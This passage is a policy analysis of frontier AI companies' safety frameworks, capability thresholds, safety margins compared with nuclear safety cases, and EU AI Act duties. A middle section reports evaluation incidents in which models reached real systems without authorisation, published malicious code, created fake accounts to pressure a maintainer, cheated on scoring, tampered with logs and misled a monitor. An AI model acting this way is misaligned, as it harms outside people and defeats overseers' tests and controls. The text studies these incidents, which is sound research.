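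METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has also written a template for companies that have no framework yet. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is based mainly on the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

| Framework | Threshold or rule for biological weapons | Main evidence |
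|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training. CB-2: a substitute for a world-leading specialist on new weapons | Expert panels, trials and automated tests, weighed together |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | Automated tests, followed by closer study with experts |
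| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Help for attackers with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests with an alert threshold |
| Amazon, 2025 | Expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon | Benchmarks, expert testing and trials with people |
| xAI, 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Share of test questions answered |
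| METR template, 2025 | Expert-level guidance that makes a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill over 100 people | Test scores similar to those of models whose developers had already taken precautions |

Most of these thresholds depend on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful". Two companies could test the same model, get the same scores and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, without either breaking its own rules.

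### Where companies use numbers

xAI's rule is the exception, since anybody with the test results can check whether the model met it. The company also required its models to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it believes. But neither number measures risk. Suppose a model answers 1 in 25 restricted questions, which is within the limit, and an attacker keeps rewording the same question. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the attacker has about an even chance of an answer after 17 attempts. The limit also doesn't distinguish a harmless answer from one that solves the hardest step in making a weapon.

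METR's template sets numerical capability thresholds. A model reaches the first cyber tier if it has a 50% success rate on hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier uses problems that would take 40 hours. These tiers fit the Code's requirement for measurable capabilities, though a company would still have to justify the choice of eight hours.

The template has no such score for biology. Instead, a model is presumed to have reached the tier if it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers decided to take precautions because they could not rule out the danger. If those three companies were too cautious or not cautious enough, any company that copied the template would repeat their error. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank for companies to fill in.

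Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets numerical thresholds for one kind of manipulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the company's autumn 2026 models. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

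Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed could handle the operational side of such a campaign. Nobody had established whether the campaign would work on real people, so Anthropic did not believe that the model had "conclusively surpassed" Tier 2. Mowshowitz objects that a company cannot treat a model as safe just because the company has not run a test the model might fail, and that Anthropic should assume Tier 2 until it can show otherwise.

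This objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic follows Mowshowitz's rule in biology. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but treats its best models as if they do. For manipulation, the same kind of doubt counted in the model's favour. The rule for handling incomplete evidence therefore affects a model's classification more than the percentage in a tier's definition does.

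### What makes a risk acceptable to Anthropic

Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model that crosses a threshold. For each threshold, the policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the CB-1 threshold, it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its parameters. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

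Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reported the model's tests at release, describes the remaining CB-1 risk as low "but still not negligible". Anthropic released the model despite this remaining risk, as its policy allows.

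Under this policy, unlike under the Code, Anthropic can weigh a model's benefits. If it relied on them in a Risk Report, it would need a different argument in its Model Report to the AI Office.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then send the Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's conduct. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, which gives people outside the leadership some chance to object. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar structure. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership made the decisions and a board committee supervised.

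At both companies, people who work there normally make the final decision. Anthropic commits to a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements.

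The first version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold safety margin between a model and a capability threshold, but Anthropic dropped it in October 2024. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". The current version does not specify the size of any margin.

In practice the company often leaves a margin by applying safeguards early. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still restricted access to sensitive biology research, as it had for the previous model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left a margin of time by setting its alert thresholds low enough to flag a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. Both methods are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from them how large an error each company has allowed for.

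### The decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic already treated its best models as having reached CB-1, so it had to decide whether they had also reached CB-2. In its June system card for Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

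Anthropic had also revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May to match the threat more closely. There is no sign that the revision changed any model's result, but a change so close to a difficult decision makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the test results did not influence the rule.

In the company's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts used the model to work on catastrophic scenarios and scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

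A second test paired PhD biologists with specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams out of five that included plant disease experts scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model.

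This result is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, since the model made up for most of the missing expertise. There are two reasons not to conclude that the model met CB-2. The experts were ordinary specialists, whereas CB-2 concerns a few hundred of the best people in the world, and the experts noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Anthropic gave similar reasons for its decision on Mythos 5.1, saying that the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

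For Mythos 5.2, participants worked for 16 hours on one of two tasks, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who called the task impossible in the time without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
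| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any plan so far | 3 out of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but much worse at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. For instance, the model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and presented small variations on existing work as novel. Anthropic therefore decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

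Mowshowitz agreed. He thought the results were a modest improvement all round, and that such a small step was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. But he wanted to know what number would have counted as crossing it. He was also not convinced that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The estimated time saved, which nearly doubled from one model to the next, illustrates his first doubt. If it rises to 25 working days for the next model, or a plan scores 5 out of 10, the policy doesn't specify whether that model will have reached CB-2. Anthropic could reach a reasonable decision in either case, but nobody outside the company could predict it or show afterwards that it was inconsistent.

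The feasibility score is probably the best evidence for the company's decision, because CB-2 depends on whether a team could complete a project. But the exercise may understate what the model can do. Its participants had 16 hours, whereas a team with millions of dollars could take months. They also ran into problems with the software around the model, which better tools might fix without any change to the model.

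Formal tests could in principle supply the missing number. Anthropic has some for CB-2, including a genetic design problem on which it can compare a model with 57 skilled people. In the earlier review, Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.1 passed these tests and that Anthropic did not consider this enough to show CB-2. Because models keep reaching the top of each formal test, the assessment has come to rely more on what Mowshowitz calls "vibe checks". He considers this fine as long as the people doing it act responsibly, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI largely have. He would not expect the same of most smaller developers, and concludes that the method cannot be a good basis for regulation.

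The decision also mattered less in practice than the attention to it suggests. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share the findings with policymakers. It had already extended the protections for the two previous Mythos models. Its recommendation to the industry is far more demanding, with security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model, but Anthropic does not commit to that unless others do the same.

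### A threshold for the company or for the model?

Around 9 November, applying another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, gave two different answers within two days. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

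The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, since other things can hold research back.

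The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the model does not meet the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

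Mowshowitz rejected the card's conclusion, citing a days-old METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central figure is just under two and the upper figure is well over it, so the estimate supports the card's admission of uncertainty better than it supports a firm answer either way.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it concludes that the model itself crosses this threshold, and the guaranteed outside review applies only to reports on such models. A company-wide finding may therefore not trigger the review. Such a forecast would be harder to disregard under the Code, which requires providers to act on risks they can reasonably foresee.

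### What happens if competitors are less careful

Anthropic's original policy was much closer to a pass/fail rule. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. These safeguards were supposed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable whatever other developers did.

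Version 3.0, published in February 2026, gave that up. Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

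Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, an argument it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it does so, it must use the Risk Report to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

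OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a narrower clause that let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

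Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset people who had valued the policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself. But he noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the old promise was weaker than many readers believed, and the new version states this more openly.

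Marginal arguments are still a problem, even though that point about the wording is fair. Five companies might each have models that add a 1% chance of a catastrophe. Each could truthfully say that it is responsible for only a fifth of the total and that stopping alone would leave most of the danger. If all five reason this way, the total stays at about 5%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted as the only developer. Each company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside, and has a commercial reason to find them inadequate.

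Anthropic tries to counter this with three commitments that work in the other direction:

- If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
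- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The conditions on the first two commitments are hard to meet. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that will. A single secretive rival could prevent the second commitment from applying. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

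Anthropic can be more cautious than this, and its policy says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company can hold a model back without a binding rule, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A signatory of the Code whose model poses an unacceptable risk has to make the risk acceptable before proceeding.

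### Independent grades

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries, that covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

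One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated level of harm and probability that the company would not exceed. Nearly all the companies also failed to state the capability level at which they would stop development.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, assessed companies' behaviour more broadly in its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D.

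SaferAI's low scores partly reflect its choice of criteria, which come from industries with accident records. AI is a young industry without such records, so it was likely to score badly. The precision of a company's policy also doesn't show how carefully the company follows it. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the new version would probably score no better on risk tolerance, since it still requires a strong argument without stating how much risk the argument must rule out.

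## How does the Code's safety margin compare with margins in nuclear safety cases?

The Code requires a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk, and British nuclear guidance is hardly more exact. Under Principle SC.7 of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026 consultation draft), an operator should identify where its safety case is uncertain and apply "appropriate conservatism", which means assuming that things are worse than they probably are. Neither document sets a number, but nuclear engineers can usually work out how big a margin is and defend it with measurements, which AI providers mostly can't do yet.

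### How a nuclear safety case builds in margin

Nuclear safety cases apply much of their caution in analysing the faults that the plant must withstand. If a reactor's main cooling pump stops, for example, the engineer has to assume that the safety systems have also had the worst possible single failure, that any equipment the rules allow to be out for maintenance is out, and that the reactor was in the most demanding state its operating rules permit. Equipment outside the safety systems might well keep working, but the engineer can't count on it.

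If the plant withstands even that, there should still be a gap between the load on its barriers and the load at which they would fail. If the calculated peak pressure in a steel vessel is 80 bar and the vessel would burst at 200 bar, the safety factor is 2.5. The real factor is probably larger, because the 80 bar figure is based on several unlikely things happening at once.

The plant also needs several layers of protection, from measures that prevent faults to emergency plans for a radioactive release, and these layers should be independent where possible. Two pumps that each fail to start 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were unconnected. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood or a faulty part used in both, they will both fail about 1 time in 1,000.

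Engineers then check for what ONR calls cliff edges, where a small change in an assumption causes a disproportionate increase in harm. A 5-metre sea wall may keep a site dry when the water reaches 4.9 metres, but water at 5.1 metres floods the pumps and their power supply together. A safety factor calculated for the wall alone would not show this. The operator has to find the water level at which the safety systems stop working and consider raising the pumps or sealing the room.

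Operators of the most hazardous plants have to consider that their analysis may be wrong, that the event that starts an accident may be worse than they assumed, and that a safety measure may be circumvented or fail in an unexpected way. These possibilities are close to the Code's three sources of uncertainty, which a provider allows for when it compares the risk with its criterion. A nuclear operator has to look for extra equipment and emergency measures, and it can't leave an accident out of this analysis just because its calculated frequency is low.

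Cautious assumptions can also compound. If three engineers in turn add 50% to a load, the final design has to withstand almost 3.4 times the original estimate, possibly without anyone having decided that it should. SC.7 therefore suggests checking the combined effect. ONR wants operators to use realistic estimates when they compare their risk with the tolerability levels, because those levels came from actual industrial risks. The margin is supposed to be in the plant's design, where an inspector can see it.

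### Why engineers can size these margins

Laboratories pull samples of steel until they break, so engineers know both the average strength and how much it varies. Operators have run pumps and valves long enough to count the failures. The physics of heat and pressure also lets engineers predict, within limits, conditions they have not tested directly. ONR expects operators to check their calculations against experience or experiments where possible, to justify any use of data beyond its known range, and to test whether the conclusions change when the assumptions do.

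Some nuclear margins are less well supported. A plant may have to withstand a flood or earthquake expected once in 10,000 years, but instrument records do not go back that far. Engineers therefore combine historical and geological evidence with expert judgement, and the uncertainty can be large.

Nobody can find the point at which an AI safeguard fails by letting a real catastrophe happen, and no theory predicts from a model's design which attacks it will be able to carry out. But providers can compare early test results with later, better ones, and evaluators have published enough of these comparisons since 2025 to give a rough idea of how large some of the errors are.

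### Capability gains after the assessment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. This attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model could not complete an attack on the second network, which simulated an industrial control system.

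AISI then received a later version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the first network and 3 of 10 on the second (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With so few attempts, luck may account for part of the difference. Still, a provider that set its margin using the April results would have needed to allow for an attack the model had never completed.

Forecasts have been unreliable too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from slightly less than threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

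AISI had checked the February estimate much as a nuclear inspector would want, by recalculating it with each model left out in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a good test of whether one unusual model had distorted the trend, but it could not show that the trend was about to change. A provider that allows for later gains by extending a past trend has the same problem.

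### Tests that understate ability

A model can do more if testers let it work for longer. They measure the amount of work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens let them achieve the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

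A sevenfold error is far larger than most engineers would cover with a safety factor, although it looks smaller as a test score. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. On a health benchmark, extra tokens beyond models' normal budget made no difference, so an allowance that suits hacking may be wrong for another risk.

Knowing when to stop testing is also hard. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on the same two simulated networks, found that performance kept rising with computing power, without a plateau. An engineer can measure a steel sample's strength by loading it until it breaks, but if a model is still improving when the testing budget runs out, the tester has established only a minimum for its capability. The relevant maximum depends on how much computing an attacker can afford,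 which grows as computing gets cheaper.

Hacking is probably one of the easier risks to measure. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and testing for harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

A different error can arise when models recognise a test, because they may behave differently than in real use. Better test design can help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built tests that none of their models could reliably tell apart from real use, though they still list test awareness as a limitation. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some apparent successes may not show the skill being tested.

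### What the 2026 incidents revealed about assessments

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers found that models had attacked real outside systems during hacking tests. These incidents are mainly evidence about the models' propensities, which providers must also assess under the Code.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. During the tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

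Anthropic's assessments were too optimistic at three points. Its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a group that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

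AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5, although the internet access there was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

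At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) used an unsanctioned channel during a week of tests that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs. A provider cannot allow for errors in a score by adding a few points if the model may be interfering with the scoring.

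These cases are limited evidence about released products, because the testers had switched off the usual safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. But it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. A larger margin on its existing test scores would not have revealed that gap.

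Nuclear engineers rely on separate layers of protection to guard against this kind of surprise, and those layers were missing here. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. AISI has since strengthened its own isolation and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

It is uncertain whether the problem has got smaller. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training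 and greater awareness of being tested are both possible reasons.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against ignoring bad behaviour that a model explains by saying it is in a simulation. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers.

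### Safeguards that fail

Evidence on safeguards is harder to turn into a safety margin. In February 2026, AISI announced that its researchers had found a way past the defences of the best-protected AI systems. The result shows that a determined attacker may defeat a safeguard that passed earlier tests, but it does not give the probability of an attacker succeeding in the next year.

Providers usually answer that they use several safeguards. As with the two pumps, the benefit depends on how often a single cause makes them all fail. Anthropic tested its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident and found that one would probably have missed it, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The same faulty reasoning therefore affected both the model and a system meant to check it. Other safeguards would have stopped the attack, but a provider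 that multiplied the safeguards' failure rates together as if they were independent would overstate the protection.

### Adding up the allowances

The hypothetical provider's model scored 38% on 100 hacking tasks, and its cyber tier begins at 50%. To allow for error, the provider adds 8 points for ability that its tests missed and 6 for improvements after the assessment, which brings the score to 52%. It must therefore treat the model as having reached the tier.

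Another provider could look at the same test and reach the opposite result. The table shows four ways of making the allowance.

| Method | Total allowance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Add 8 and 6 | 14 points | 52% |
| Add 8 and 3, because few upgrades are planned | 11 points | 49% |
| Treat 8 and 6 as independent errors | 10 points | 48% |
| Treat them as independent, and allow 8 more for the small number of tasks | 12.8 points | 50.8% |

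The third method is based on the idea that independent errors will rarely all be large at once. If each allowance is set so that the error would exceed it only 1 time in 20, statisticians add the squares of the allowances and take the square root, so allowances of 8 and 6 combine to √(8² + 6²) = 10. The fourth method also allows for the 100 tasks being only a sample of everything a hacker might attempt. A model with a true success rate of 46% could score 38% by chance, so the provider adds another 8² before taking the root.

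The independence assumption is doubtful here. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so an upgrade could raise both the model's score and the amount that a limited test misses. The two errors would then tend to be large together. If their correlation is above about 0.46, the total for the original two allowances exceeds 12 points and the model reaches the tier.

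The square-root method also works only for errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and cutting a test short hides ability but hardly ever exaggerates it. If the provider stopped its tests at 10 million tokens and has good reason to think that this hid about 8 points, it should correct the score by the full 8 points, to 46%, before deciding how much margin it needs for what it doesn't know. The remaining 4 points would not cover its allowance for later improvement.

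There could also be a cliff edge, where a small rise in the test score means a large rise in danger. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's first network, and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of attacks. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 98% more than half. Real models can retry a step, so the increase may be less sharp, but it could still be large. The Code does not specifically require a check for cliff edges, though a provider could include one when it describes the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

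Being cautious at every step also has a drawback. If the provider added all three allowances, the adjusted score would be 60%, and the provider might restrict a useful model because of errors that are unlikely to occur together. This is the AI equivalent of the accumulated conservatism that SC.7 warns about.

### Is a margin useful without a number?

An unquantified margin arguably does little to constrain a provider, because a claim to have left "appropriate" room for error can hardly be proved wrong. SaferAI's graders made a related complaint in 2025, when they gave one company a score of 25% for explaining how it allowed for improvements after training and wanted to see the forecasts behind its "safety buffer".

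The other view is that stating even a rough margin opens a provider's assumptions to challenge. The AI Office could compare the hypothetical 8 points with AISI's results and ask for another test with a larger budget. If the model later gained 15 points, the original allowance of 6 would be on record. This matters because Samwald and colleagues list the accuracy of past assessments among the things a margin should reflect. Over several models, a provider could build the kind of error record that nuclear engineers already have.

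The second view is more convincing, provided that the provider gives each allowance separately and explains the evidence for it. A number can still be misleading. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin because it thought the science could not support a precise figure, and a provider that wants to pass can choose 3 points instead of 6. But a provider that leaves out the number still has to guess that 12 points are enough.

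Under the Code, the provider has to put its acceptance criteria in the Framework, but the details of the margin go in the Model Report, which the provider completes after it has seen the test results. The Code does not clearly require the provider to fix the size of the margin before testing. If the hypothetical provider had committed in the Framework, before testing, to allowances of 8 and 6 points and to adding them, it could not have switched to a more convenient method once the model scored 38%.

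## Must a provider reduce a risk that is already acceptable?

Suppose the hypothetical provider adds its allowances, treats its model as having reached the cyber tier, and fits a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. With the filter in place and the safety margin included, it judges the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 of the Code then allows it to release the model. A British dutyholder with a tolerable risk would still have to add any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

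*The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) and *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) both describe a process that ends once the risk meets criteria set in advance. But these are short summaries, and some wording in the Act and the Code could support a duty to reduce the risk further.

### Arguments for a hidden duty

The best argument that a provider must reduce an already acceptable risk comes from the AI Act. Article 55(1), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and contains no exception for risks that are already acceptable. The same paragraph requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection, so the legislators specified a sufficient standard where they wanted one. Because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, a provider could in principle satisfy the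 Code and still fall short of Article 55.

The Code's recitals give this reading some support. Recital (a) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. The hypothetical provider has found the risk of a cyberattack acceptable but has not ruled it out, so on a literal reading it may still need state-of-the-art safeguards. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, and recital (i) calls for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Measure 1.2 also tells signatories to implement mitigations continuously throughout a model's life, without limiting this to unacceptable risks.

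### Arguments against

The word "mitigate" does not specify how much a risk must be reduced or when reduction can stop. A provider could claim to comply by making any reduction at all, while a strict regulator could claim that no reduction was ever enough. The Code uses acceptability as the standard. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement safety mitigations "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and Commitment 6 gives the same purpose for security. In the full assessment, the step of adding safeguards applies only if the provider has not found the risks acceptable. The glossary also supports stopping at acceptability, since an appropriate measure has to be necessary for its purpose. If a risk is already acceptable, a further safeguard, such as a second filter, is not necessary to make it so.

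The recital on precaution gives limited support to the view that providers must reduce risks that are already acceptable. Its only stated consequence is that providers should extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. This may lead them to identify more risks, but it does not determine how far to reduce each one.

Recital (c) requires mitigation to be proportionate to the risk, which is a good argument only against a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost. It doesn't rule out an ALARP duty, because ALARP is itself a test of proportion, and a cheap safeguard that removes a lot of risk is proportionate on almost any view.

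The drafting history is a stronger argument that signatories can stop once a risk is acceptable. The third draft committed them to reduce acceptable risks further "as appropriate", and the drafters removed that commitment. The Code therefore probably allows signatories to stop at that point. It is less certain that Article 55 does, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

Two parts of the Code come closer to the British duty. A provider must protect its models from theft with the security measures in Appendix 4 or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. This resembles HSE's rule that good practice applies whatever the risk estimate, although the Code exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download. The provider must also keep its Framework "at least state-of-the-art", so it may have to tighten its acceptance criteria as methods for setting them improve.

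The Code gives a provider little reason to revisit an acceptable risk when somebody invents a better safeguard. The provider has to update its Model Report if something undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable, but a better or cheaper filter would not do that. Under ALARP, the same filter could change what a dutyholder has to do even if the risk stayed the same.

### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

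The AI Act contains an explicit duty to reduce acceptable risks, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sifts job applications or decides who gets credit, rather than to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage each hazard so that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development.

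Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants slightly more often than younger ones, and its developer considers the remaining difference acceptable. Read literally, Article 9 still requires the developer to retrain the tool if that would shrink the difference, even at great expense. But the article covers only risks that the developer can "reasonably" mitigate through design, development or technical information, and the developer should strike an appropriate balance when choosing measures. A developer could use either phrase to argue that cost matters.

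The Commission's original proposal in 2021 was stricter still and required reduction "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to EU law on medical devices, where it had already caused trouble. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. A clarification then excluded "economic considerations" altogether. The bodies that certify medical devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document.

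Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a duty to ignore cost encourages companies to hide the trade-offs they make. They suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's. ALARP lets a company consider cost but gives more weight to safety, and some versions increase that weight as the risk grows. They thought this suited AI because its dangers include unlikely but very serious events.

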